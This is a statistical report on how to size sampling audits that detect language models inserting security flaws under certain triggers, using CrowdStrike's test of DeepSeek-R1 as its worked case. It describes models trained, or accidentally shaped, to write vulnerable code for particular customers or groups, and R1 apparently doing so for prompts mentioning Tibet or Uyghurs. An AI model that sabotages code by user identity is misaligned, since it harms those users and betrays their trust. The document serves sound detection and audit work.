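# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in sampling audits for inserted vulnerabilities

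## What a sampling audit measures and how many completions it needs

A sampling audit is a statistical test for sabotage in a language model that writes code. The auditor asks the model for many programs under different stated circumstances (for a bank, say, or for a hospital in a named country) and checks whether the share of programs with security flaws is higher under some circumstances than others. Someone could train a model to write secure code for most customers and flawed code for a few, or ordinary training could produce the same behavior by accident. A single flawed program is poor evidence of either, because ordinary models write many of them. The auditor therefore compares the rates of flawed programs, and can largely calculate beforehand how small a difference the audit can detect.

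### Why auditors sample at all

Inspecting the model directly would be better than sampling its output. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds, but nobody can yet find an intention in them. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike ran, without any outside filter, the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that its Chinese developer had released openly. The researchers could also read the model's written-out reasoning. They found that the security of its code changed with political terms in the prompt, but said they lacked the information to explain why.

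That leaves the model's behavior, which is partly random. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software then picks one by chance, so the same prompt can yield different programs on different runs. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this variation mainly to the settings that control the choice, and lists floating-point arithmetic, unreliable GPU calculations and some model architectures as other possible causes. How much the variation matters depends on the task. For refusals of harmful requests, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from the model Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt for only 92.5 percent of prompts.

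Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely the model picks unlikely fragments of text, can reduce the randomness in an audit, but it has drawbacks. Yu and colleagues left it at its default because a temperature of zero can hurt performance and may not make the output repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, objects on statistical grounds that lowering the temperature changes the behavior of the model being studied and may only move the noise elsewhere. In his example of a true/false test, lowering the temperature to zero removes the variation between repeated answers to one question but triples the variation between questions.

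Ordinary models also write a lot of insecure code without any sabotage. Tihanyi and colleagues checked 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62 percent vulnerable, according to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026). *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) cites analyses that found vulnerabilities in roughly 40 percent of the suggestions that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, made in security-sensitive contexts. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports flaws in every script that three models produced.

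These figures differ widely partly because of the judge, which is whatever labels a completion vulnerable or not. The judge can be a static analyzer (a program that scans source code for known bad patterns), a language model, a working exploit or a person, and sampling more completions does not correct its errors. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports that in code from Copilot, the static analyzer CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18 percent of samples, while manual inspection found it in 74 percent.

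### Conditions, rates and two kinds of error

*SecDrift* (2026) follows the usual audit design. It posed coding tasks for nine types of weakness, five times each, to seven models. It then posed tasks for the same nine weaknesses with each of eight customer sectors stated. A *completion* is one output of the model in response to one prompt. A *condition* is one version of the context that goes with the task, and the *baseline* is the condition with no added context, against which the auditor compares the others. The *vulnerability rate* of a condition is the share of its scored completions in which the judge finds a security flaw. A *trigger* is a context that makes the model insert flaws, whether by design or by accident of training. The auditor does not know beforehand whether any condition contains a trigger.

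In each condition, the model has some underlying probability of writing a vulnerable program, and the audit estimates that probability from a finite sample. Because such estimates are uncertain, *SecureForge* (2026) reports vulnerability rates with 95 percent intervals. Measured rates can differ by chance even when the underlying probabilities are the same, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to treat as real.

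The *significance level* is the chance of a false alarm allowed in a single test when there is no real difference. By convention it is 5 percent, though an auditor who tests many conditions needs a stricter level. *Power* is the chance that the test detects a real difference of a given size. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), a guide for surgeons planning clinical trials, gives 80 and 90 percent as the usual choices. At 80 percent power, one audit in five misses a trigger of exactly the strength the audit was designed to detect.

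The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest rise that a given sample detects with stated power. Miller recommends calculating it in advance to decide whether a test is worth running. *SecDrift*'s design yields 45 completions for one model in one sector. If the baseline rate were 19 percent, the minimum detectable effect would be about 27 percentage points, and the test would miss a doubling of the rate about half the time (own arithmetic, assuming independent completions and a 5 percent level). Pooling sectors or models raises the count, but it also dilutes the signal from any one sector that contains a trigger.

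### The formula for comparing two rates

If a condition's true vulnerability rate is $p$, the rate measured from $n$ completions typically deviates from $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the standard error. CrowdStrike measured a rate of 19 percent for DeepSeek-R1 with no trigger words in the prompt. If that is the true rate, the standard error for 100 completions is 3.9 points. The difference between two such samples has a standard error of 5.5 points, because their variances add. Two conditions with the same true rate of 19 percent and 100 completions each will therefore show measured rates that differ by 11 points or more about one time in twenty (own arithmetic).

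A two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which counts falls as well as rises, calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.960 standard errors. If the true rise sat exactly at that cut-off, half of all samples would fall short of it. To get 80 percent of samples over the line, the true rise has to lie another 0.842 standard errors higher. Solving for the sample size gives the formula in Hickey and colleagues:

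$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of completions per condition, $p_1$ is the baseline rate, $p_2$ is the rate under the trigger and $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. With a significance level $\alpha$ of 0.05 and power $1-\beta$ of 0.80, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.960 and $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842. The square root containing $\bar p$ reflects the sampling noise when both conditions have the same rate and is used to limit false alarms, while the one containing $p_1$ and $p_2$ reflects the noise when the trigger does raise the rate and is used to limit misses.

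For a rise from 19 to 29 percent the steps are these (own arithmetic):

- The average rate is 0.24. Then 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.3648, whose square root is 0.6040, and multiplying by 1.960 gives 1.1838.
- The separate variances are 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.1539 and 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.2059. They add up to 0.3598, whose square root is 0.5998, and multiplying by 0.842 gives 0.5051.
- The sum of the two products is 1.6889, and its square is 2.852.
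- The squared rise is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Dividing 2.852 by 0.01 gives about 285 completions in each condition.

The same steps give the other rows of the table below. The values are this report's own calculations, using the formula from Hickey and colleagues. They assume a two-sided 5 percent significance level, 80 percent power, equal numbers of completions in both conditions, and independent completions.

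| Baseline rate | Rate under the trigger | Rise in points | Relative increase | Completions per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 20% | 1 | 5% | about 24,600 |
| 19% | 22% | 3 | 16% | about 2,840 |
| 19% | 24% | 5 | 26% | about 1,060 |
| 19% | 29% | 10 | 53% | about 285 |
| 19% | 39% | 20 | 105% | about 80 |

Published figures for nearby rates match the formula to within one per group. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a lookup table from MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, gives 295 per group for 20 against 30 percent and 83 for 20 against 40 percent, where the formula gives 294 and 82. For other values, the statistics language R has a standard function, `power.prop.test`, which Dalgaard documents in *Power Calculations for Two-Sample Test for Proportions*. The call `power.prop.test(p1 = 0.19, p2 = 0.29, power = 0.80)` reproduces the worked example.

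Smaller rises require many more completions to detect because the standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size. To detect a rise half as large with the same error rates, an auditor must halve the standard error, which takes about four times as many completions. Going from ten points to five multiplies the requirement by 3.7 rather than 4, because a rate of 24 percent has slightly less sampling noise than a rate of 29 percent.

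Other choices change the required sample size much less. For the ten-point rise, 90 percent power takes about 380 completions per condition instead of 285. A one-sided test, which checks only for a rise, takes about 225, provided the auditor commits to it before seeing the data. Knowing the baseline precisely helps more. *Sample sizes required*, in the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives a formula for comparing one sample with a known rate, which yields about 133 at the same two-sided level (all figures are this report's own arithmetic). An audit with dozens of conditions and one shared baseline should therefore sample that baseline far more heavily than any other condition. All these formulas approximate the exact binomial distribution with a normal curve. NIST describes a correction that adds one divided by the rise, which is ten completions here.

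The assumption of independence is less likely to hold. Auditors seldom write 285 different tasks; they send a smaller number several times each. Completions of the same task resemble one another, since some tasks are much more likely than others to produce a flaw. Miller warns that treating repeated answers as independent draws gives wrong standard errors, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, repeats the warning. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Making up for that difference by sampling alone would take nine times as many passages.

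Repeating each question helps up to a point. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Using ten times as many questions instead would lower it to about 4.2 (own calculation), because repeats average out random variation in the answers to each question but don't reduce the variation between questions.

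Auditors can pose the same tasks in every condition and compare the results task by task. This cancels much of the difference in difficulty, and in another of Miller's examples it cuts the variance by a third. The table is therefore a rough guide. A well-paired audit may need fewer completions than the table suggests, while an audit of a trigger that acts on only a few kinds of task may need many more tasks.

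### A flaw that never turns up at baseline

So far the inserted flaws have looked like the ones the model makes anyway. Suppose instead that, under the trigger, the model writes code that sends passwords to a particular web address that no legitimate program would contain. The auditor no longer needs to compare rates, because a single completion containing that address is enough to show that the flaw was inserted. The auditor only needs to work out how many completions to sample to make finding one likely.

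If a share $p$ of completions contains the marked flaw, the chance that $n$ independent completions all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1 percent, $0.99^{299}$ is 0.0495, so 299 completions give a 95 percent chance of seeing the flaw at least once. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also finds that safety tests in general need 299 trials to keep the risk of a false all-clear below 5 percent when the harm rate is 1 percent. For an 80 percent chance, the power used in the table above, 161 completions are enough (own arithmetic).

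The same calculation gives an upper limit on the rate when an audit finds no vulnerabilities. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$, a result known as the "rule of three". If none of $n$ completions contains a vulnerability, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at most $3/n$. This limit is 1 percent for 300 completions and 0.1 percent for 3,000.

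Many doctors learned the rule from Eypasch (1995), *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which took it from the Canadian statistician Hanley. Surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic blood vessel injuries. Eypasch calculated that, depending on the series, these records were compatible with a true risk of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100. A clean audit likewise puts an upper limit on the rate under the conditions the auditor tried, and that limit is often higher than the word "clean" suggests. It also gives little information about rates just below the limit. Kaur calculated that shifting the odds tenfold from a harm rate of 1 percent toward a rate of 0.5 percent takes 458 clean trials rather than 299.

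A few hundred baseline completions cannot establish that a flaw never occurs at baseline. By the rule of three, finding no flaw in 300 completions still allows a baseline rate of up to 1 percent. The auditor has to rely instead on the nature of the flaw, since no honest program sends passwords to that address. On the counts alone, one sighting against none would be worthless as evidence, because in a harmless model a single sighting is equally likely to fall in either condition. Six against none is the smallest such result that passes a two-sided 5 percent test. The chance of all six falling in the same condition is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent, while for five it is about 6 percent. For an 80 percent chance of at least six sightings of a flaw that appears in 1 percent of completions, the auditor needs about 790 completions per condition (own arithmetic).

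That is still far fewer completions than the table requires. Suppose sabotage affects 1 percent of completions. If it leaves a recognizable mark, finding it takes 299 completions. If it uses common flaws and the baseline vulnerability rate is 19 percent, the rate rises to 20 percent at most, and detecting that increase takes about 24,600 completions per condition, some 80 times as many. If the sabotage strikes programs at random, 19 percent of them would have been vulnerable anyway, so the rate rises only to 19.8 percent and the requirement grows to about 37,400 (own arithmetic).

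The gap comes from noise in the baseline, since the sabotage is equally rare in both cases. The number of completions needed to detect a one-point rise closely tracks that noise. The formula gives about 2,300 completions per condition from a baseline of 1 percent, 8,200 from 5 percent, 24,600 from 19 percent and 39,300 from 50 percent, where the noise peaks (own arithmetic). Rarity also increases the number needed, but less steeply when the baseline is zero. Halving the frequency of a marked flaw doubles the number of completions, while halving a rise in rate roughly quadruples it. A marked flaw that appeared only once in 8,200 completions would take no more completions to find than a one-point rise from 19 percent takes in each condition.

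Kaur makes a similar point using bits of evidence, each of which doubles or halves the odds that a model is safe. Suppose a test draws harmful output from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and from a safe model 10 percent of the time. One run with no harmful output then provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If the safe model instead produces harmful output 85 percent of the time, five such runs together provide only 2.92 bits.

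An auditor can lower the baseline flaw rate, and so need fewer completions, by choosing tasks that the model rarely gets wrong or by counting only one type of flaw. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* applies the same two-rate formula to repeat operations on broken ankles and needs 433 patients per group to tell 5 percent from 10. Detecting the same five-point rise from 19 percent takes 1,060 completions. But counting only one type of flaw means guessing which type a saboteur would pick, and the audit will miss any other type.

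## CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 with 250 completions per condition

CrowdStrike released its audit of DeepSeek-R1 in November 2025. It covered 121 conditions with up to 250 completions each, compared with 45 in *SecDrift* for one model in one sector. The main finding was that R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt placed the customer in Tibet. The evidence for this looks weak in a simple calculation, but it may be stronger because CrowdStrike posed the same tasks in every condition. Nobody can check this without the results for each task.

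### How CrowdStrike set up the audit

The research began with a general question about the risks of R1 as a coding assistant, according to the notes for CrowdStrike's podcast episode *Prompted to Fail* (2025) with Stefan Stein, who manages the data science team behind the study. The team compiled 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as database interactions, web development and cryptography. For each task, it varied only the system prompt, the instruction that a model receives before the user's request. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The other conditions added a phrase about the customer, a phrase about a place or political group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

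CrowdStrike reports 121 configurations and lists the phrases, but doesn't explain how it combined them. The list has 13 named organizations, 11 generic settings such as a healthcare provider, and 8 geopolitical phrases. Pairing each generic setting (or none) with each geopolitical phrase (or none) gives 12 × 9 = 108 combinations, and adding the 13 organizations, each used alone, gives 121 (own arithmetic). On this reading, the baseline is the single configuration with nothing added.

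CrowdStrike combined 50 tasks with 121 configurations to make 6,050 prompts. It sent every prompt to each model five times, collecting 30,250 completions from each. A language model judge scored every program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), and a human annotator checked a small sample of the scores.

When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 percent, against 19 percent at baseline. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50 percent. The company also reports "statistically significant deviations" for several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. It says a smaller model trained on R1's responses often showed stronger biases.

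In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application with several of the suspect phrases in the prompt, including a reference to Uyghurs. Every version had severe vulnerabilities, and 35 percent stored passwords with insecure hashing or no hashing. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws. The follow-up is closer to anecdotal evidence than to a second audit because CrowdStrike doesn't say how many versions it generated, and the two requests differ in more than the group they mention.

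CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", may have taught the model to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with negative traits. The model might then behave worse in general when those words appear, including when it writes code. CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training aimed at one behavior unintentionally changes others.

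Two months earlier, CrowdStrike had left more explanations open. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a Washington Post report in which Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and other experts offered three: deliberate sabotage under government directives, poor training data from regions such as Tibet, and a model that infers on its own that a rebellious region should get flawed code. All three would raise the vulnerability rate, so a larger sample would not help to distinguish them.

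### Reconstructing the comparison

CrowdStrike's post does not include confidence intervals, the number of completions per condition or the name of the test behind the word "significant". Its design had 50 tasks posed five times each, which makes 250 completions per condition. Of those, 27.2 percent is exactly 68, and 19 percent, which must be rounded, could be either 47 or 48.

The test statistic $z$ divides the measured rise by its standard error, calculated as if both conditions had the same true rate:

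$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}} = \frac{0.272 - 0.190}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.231 \times 0.769 / 250}} = \frac{0.082}{0.0377} \approx 2.2$$

If the Tibet phrase had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time (p = 0.026 for a baseline count of 47 and 0.034 for 48). The 95 percent interval for the rise runs from 0.8 to 15.6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a near doubling of the rate (own arithmetic, as are the other figures in this reconstruction).

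If the true rates are 19 and 27.2 percent, a test with 250 completions per condition has about 59 percent power to detect the difference. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 414 completions per condition. With 250, the minimum detectable effect at 80 percent power is 10.7 percentage points.

The 59 percent power was computed from the measured rise, so it follows almost directly from the p-value and is not a separate argument against the finding. A p-value of 0.03 always corresponds to a little under 60 percent power. The figure is useful for planning a repeat, because a team that ran the same comparison again would miss a true rise of 8.2 points about four times in ten. Low power also inflates the effects that get reported. If the true rise were 5 points, this test would detect it only 27 percent of the time, in samples where the measured rise exceeded about 7 points.

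The reconstruction assumes, among other things, that 19 and 27.2 percent measure the same thing. They probably do, since CrowdStrike compares them and its "almost 50%" roughly fits the 43 percent relative increase from 19 to 27.2. CrowdStrike calls the first figure the rate of "vulnerable" code and the second the rate of code with "severe" vulnerabilities, which is probably just loose wording. If the terms instead refer to different cut-offs on the judge's scale, the baseline rate of severe flaws would be lower than 19 percent and the rise larger than 8.2 points.

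The calculation also assumes that both conditions had 250 scored completions. The 27.2 percent figure is a whole number of 250ths, but this is weak support because one in four percentages with a single decimal is too. Slashdot's extract from the Washington Post gives another figure that fits, 22.8 percent (57 of 250) for industrial control systems with no place named. The 42.1 percent it gives for systems run by the Islamic State does not fit, presumably because refusals left fewer programs to score. The baseline may rest on more than 250 completions if CrowdStrike pooled several neutral configurations. If the baseline were known exactly, $z$ would be 3.3 instead of 2.2.

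The calculation also treats the Tibet condition as if CrowdStrike had chosen it in advance, but it was one of 121. CrowdStrike may also have based its general statement about Tibet on a different test. Twelve of the configurations mention Tibet, and together they have up to 3,000 completions, enough by the two-rate formula to detect a rise of about three percentage points from 19 percent.

The Tibet prompt differs from the baseline in two ways, because it also mentions an industrial control system, which the Washington Post described as the riskiest type of request. To isolate the effect of "based in Tibet", the 27.2 percent rate for that prompt has to be compared with the 22.8 percent rate for industrial control systems. If both figures come from the same data and the same scale, the rise is 4.4 points, with $z$ = 1.1 and a p-value of 0.26. With 250 completions per condition, the test had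 only about 20 percent power to detect a true rise of that size, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 1,520 completions per condition.

### Five repeats of 50 tasks

All these figures wrongly treat the 250 completions as independent. The rise from 19 to 27.2 percent is about 20 extra vulnerable programs. Suppose 20 tasks each produced one more vulnerable program out of five than at baseline, and the other 30 tasks did not change. All 20 tasks would almost never move in the same direction by chance.

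Now suppose that four tasks went from no flawed programs to five out of five, and the other 46 did not change. If each of the four had been equally likely to move either way, all four would have moved in the same direction one time in eight (own arithmetic). The totals are the same in both cases, so the calculation with 250 completions gives the same p-value for both and cannot distinguish a broad change in the model from a quirk in four tasks.

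The usual way to express this is the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the variance in the results that comes from differences between tasks. If $\rho$ is 0, a second completion of a task is as informative as a completion of a new task. If $\rho$ is 1, the model either always or never writes a flaw in a given task, and the repeats add nothing. With $m$ completions per task, each completion contributes its own variance $\sigma^2$ plus a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with each of the $m-1$ others. The variance of the task's average is therefore

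$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. The effective sample size is the number of completions divided by the design effect. With five repeats and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 250 completions estimate a single vulnerability rate about as precisely as 83 independent ones would. The standard error of the 19 percent baseline grows from 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points (own arithmetic).

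The value of 0.5 is only an example, and $\rho$ can't be estimated from CrowdStrike's post. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured $\rho$ in an experiment with a similar design. They gave 99 recent LeetCode programming problems to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs each, and checked every program with the site's judge. The median $\rho$ was 0.744, and values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On about 80 percent of problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. At the median value, CrowdStrike's 250 completions would give as much information as about 63 independent ones (own arithmetic).

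That may be too pessimistic for a security audit. Zhou and colleagues scored whether programs worked, not whether they were secure, and used a low temperature of 0.3. Higher temperatures make repeats differ more and so lower $\rho$. Zhou and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other settings.

No matter how many completions an auditor draws from one task, they are never worth more than $1/\rho$ independent completions. If $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is two, so 50 tasks can't provide more than 100 effective completions for a single rate. The same limit applies to asking a judge about one program repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 for repeated ratings by language models on one test set, which made ten ratings worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

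### Comparing each task with itself

An audit needs the difference between two rates, and for that purpose CrowdStrike's design is much better than the effective sample size suggests. Because both conditions share the same tasks, much of the difference in difficulty cancels, and Miller's formula for paired comparisons shows what is left. For $T$ tasks with $K$ repeats in each condition, the standard error of the average difference is

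$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average random variation between completions of the same task in each condition, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the true change between conditions. It would be zero if the Tibet phrase raised the chance of a flaw by the same amount in every task. A phrase about industrial control systems, however, may change how a model handles network code but not how it handles cryptography. Sabotage aimed at one kind of task would also make $\omega^2$ large. Repeating each task reduces the effect of the random variation between completions, but not the effect of $\omega^2$.

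The size of $\omega^2$ depends on how closely a task's chance of a flaw in one condition tracks its chance in the other. The table below applies the formula to CrowdStrike's comparison for different values of this correlation. The values were calculated for this report and assume 50 tasks, five repeats, rates of 19 and 27.2 percent, and $\rho = 0.5$ in both conditions.

| Correlation between the conditions | Standard error of the rise | z | p-value |
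|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as with different tasks in each) | 6.5 points | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 points | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 points | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 points | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.7 points | 3.0 | 0.002 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the loss from clustering and the gain from pairing cancel, so the result matches the calculation with 250 independent completions. At higher correlations, the evidence is stronger than that calculation suggests. The published percentages are therefore compatible with either an unremarkable result or a fairly convincing one.

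The correlation may well be high, because the same model does the same tasks under nearly the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues estimate that their paired design, with 99 problems and five runs, could detect a difference of about 5 points between their two prompts with 80 percent power. With 50 tasks, the detectable difference would be about 7 points, and CrowdStrike's design would have roughly 90 percent power to detect a rise of 8.2 points (own arithmetic). But the prompts used by Zhou and colleagues differed only in how detailed the instructions were, and a trigger that acts on a few kinds of task would produce a lower correlation.

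CrowdStrike could settle the matter with data it already has. For each task, it would subtract the share of vulnerable programs at baseline from the share in the Tibet condition. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 50 differences divided by the square root of 50, and it accounts for both clustering and pairing. Another way to account for both is to repeatedly draw random sets of whole tasks from the data and measure how much the average difference varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes a test for changes in a model's behavior, resamples whole questions for this reason and also compares two samples of one unchanged model as a check. These methods are not new, and the routines in the software library *evalci* are, by its own description, decades old.

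### These 50 tasks or coding tasks in general

Whether $\omega^2$ belongs in the standard error depends on what the auditor wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of guidance from February 2026, separates a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions; each needs its own calculation. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, an interval that pooled all runs and treated them as independent was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems themselves.

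For a claim about CrowdStrike's 50 tasks alone, the standard error only has to include the randomness between completions. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the standard error of the rise is 2.7 points and $z$ is 3.1 (own arithmetic), which would be good evidence that the longer prompt changed R1's code on those tasks. It would not be evidence that customers in Tibet get worse code in general, which is how readers will understand the headline. That claim requires the 50 tasks to represent all the others that customers might pose, so the standard error also has to include $\omega^2$.

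NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, a family of regression models that separately estimate the variation between questions and within them. These models give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions. With only 50 tasks, an auditor should also report the plain paired difference.

### More tasks or more repeats

An auditor with a larger budget can write more tasks or run the existing ones more times. The next table uses the same assumptions as the previous one, with a correlation of 0.8 between the conditions. The last column assumes 80 percent power (own arithmetic).

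| Tasks | Repeats | Completions per condition | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 3.8 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.3 points | 9.2 points |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.7 points | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.7 points | 7.5 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.1 points | 5.8 points |

Doubling the number of tasks would have lowered the minimum detectable effect slightly more than repeating the original 50 any number of times. Posing 250 tasks once each would have lowered it to 8.2 points, the rise that CrowdStrike reported, without any extra completions.

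Repeats help more in a paired comparison of two models than in measuring one model's score. A single score varies mostly because problems differ in difficulty, while the randomness of the answers makes up more of the noise in a paired comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited repeats could narrow the interval around a model's score by only 14 percent for the median model, and by 23 percent at most. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging over repeats can increase power a great deal. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to pass a 5 percent test without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4.

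Whether repeats are worth paying for in an audit therefore depends on what a new task costs. Each repeat of a CrowdStrike task required 121 completions, one for every configuration. Under the table's assumptions, five repeats were the best choice only if writing one more task cost about as much as 620 completions (own arithmetic, adapting the cost formula of Zhou and colleagues). That is conceivable if a security expert writes and checks each task by hand. If tasks are cheaper, an auditor should write more of them and repeat each less often, but at least twice, because one run per task is not enough to tell how much of the variation is random. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three runs.

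*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to run several trials per item, choose the number of items by power analysis where possible, and report uncertainty. However, it deals mainly with capability tests and explicitly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which include sampling audits such as CrowdStrike's.

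CrowdStrike tested one phrase for each circumstance, such as "based in Tibet", and another phrase with the same meaning might have given a different rate. Adding tasks or repeats would not solve this problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that the usual intervals leave out variation from prompt wording and from the choice of judge, and that this variation doesn't shrink as items are added. Its size differs by task. When Messing had three models classify answers as safe or unsafe, disagreement between them over particular items accounted for 44 percent of the variance and prompt wording for only 4 percent. No comparable figure exists for CrowdStrike's phrases. To make a claim about Tibet rather than about one particular phrase, an auditor would have to write several versions of each phrase and treat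 them as a sample too.

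## False alarms among CrowdStrike's 121 conditions

CrowdStrike's design allows 120 comparisons between the baseline and a prompt with something added. The reconstructed Tibet result, with a p-value of about 0.03, would be modest evidence if it were the only comparison, but it is unremarkable among 120. If none of the added phrases had any effect, at least one comparison would still give a p-value of 0.03 or less about 64 percent of the time (own arithmetic, as are the other calculations about this audit given without a source).

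### What chance produces in 120 comparisons

A test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless comparisons, so 120 harmless comparisons produce six false alarms on average, three rises and three falls. If the comparisons were independent, the audit would have about a 0.2 percent chance of producing no false alarms.

The tests are not independent, because all of them use the same baseline sample. If that sample happens to contain few flaws, every other condition looks worse than it is. The average is still six false alarms per audit, but they cluster in some audits. With 250 completions per condition, about 19 percent of audits would have none, so the *familywise error rate*, the chance of at least one false alarm among all the tests, is about 81 percent. In one audit in twenty, the baseline sample's flaw rate differs from the true rate by about two standard errors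 or more. At least 25 harmless conditions, on average, then differ significantly from the baseline, nearly all in the same direction.

The highest rate in the list is also misleading. Suppose all 120 conditions have a true vulnerability rate of 19 percent. With 250 completions each, their measured rates would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above 19 percent. The top condition would therefore measure about 25 percent even though no condition raises the true rate. About 11 percent of such audits would include a condition at 27.2 percent or above.

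That figure is much lower than 64 percent because the calculation uses 19 percent as the true rate. CrowdStrike may have estimated the 19 percent from only 250 completions. If the true rate were 21.5 percent, one standard error higher, the top harmless condition would typically reach 28 percent, and the Tibet prompt would not stand out.

Using the same tasks in every condition helps CrowdStrike, because differences in task difficulty don't add to the scatter. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the rates for harmless conditions would scatter by only 1.8 percentage points, and the highest would be about 23.5 percent. A table of all 121 measured rates would show the actual scatter, but CrowdStrike's post gives only two rates for R1.

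### The complaint that CrowdStrike picked an extreme case

Uren (2025), in the Lawfare newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, raised this problem within days of CrowdStrike's post. He called the finding "genuinely concerning" but suspected the company of cherry-picking. The post gave a rate for one specific scenario, an industrial control system in Tibet, but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. Uren assumed those results were less bad.

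The Tibet prompt probably had the highest rate of severe flaws among the politically sensitive conditions. CrowdStrike wrote that politically sensitive topics raise the likelihood of such flaws "by up to 50%", and it gives the Tibet prompt as an example of an increase of almost 50 percent. But if the Washington Post's figures come from the same data, another condition had a higher rate, because prompts for systems run by the Islamic State had a rate of 42.1 percent.

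The same caution applies to the lowest vulnerability rates. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that the most secure code in the tests was for American clients, but the lowest of 120 harmless conditions would have a measured rate of about 13 percent by chance alone.

CrowdStrike could reply that it didn't rely on a single condition, since the phrases it reports as significant include Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Anyone looking for political bias in a Chinese model would have tried these phrases first, and CrowdStrike itself calls such biases "easy to anticipate". Random false alarms would be less likely to match a prediction.

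How much less likely depends on which conditions were significant. Six of the eight geopolitical phrases concern matters sensitive in China (the other two are the USA and the Islamic State). If CrowdStrike combined each phrase with 11 settings or none, 72 of the 120 conditions contain a sensitive phrase. Three false alarms scattered at random would all land on sensitive conditions about one time in five, so such a match is weak evidence against false alarms. A baseline sample that was low by chance would also produce several apparent rises at once.

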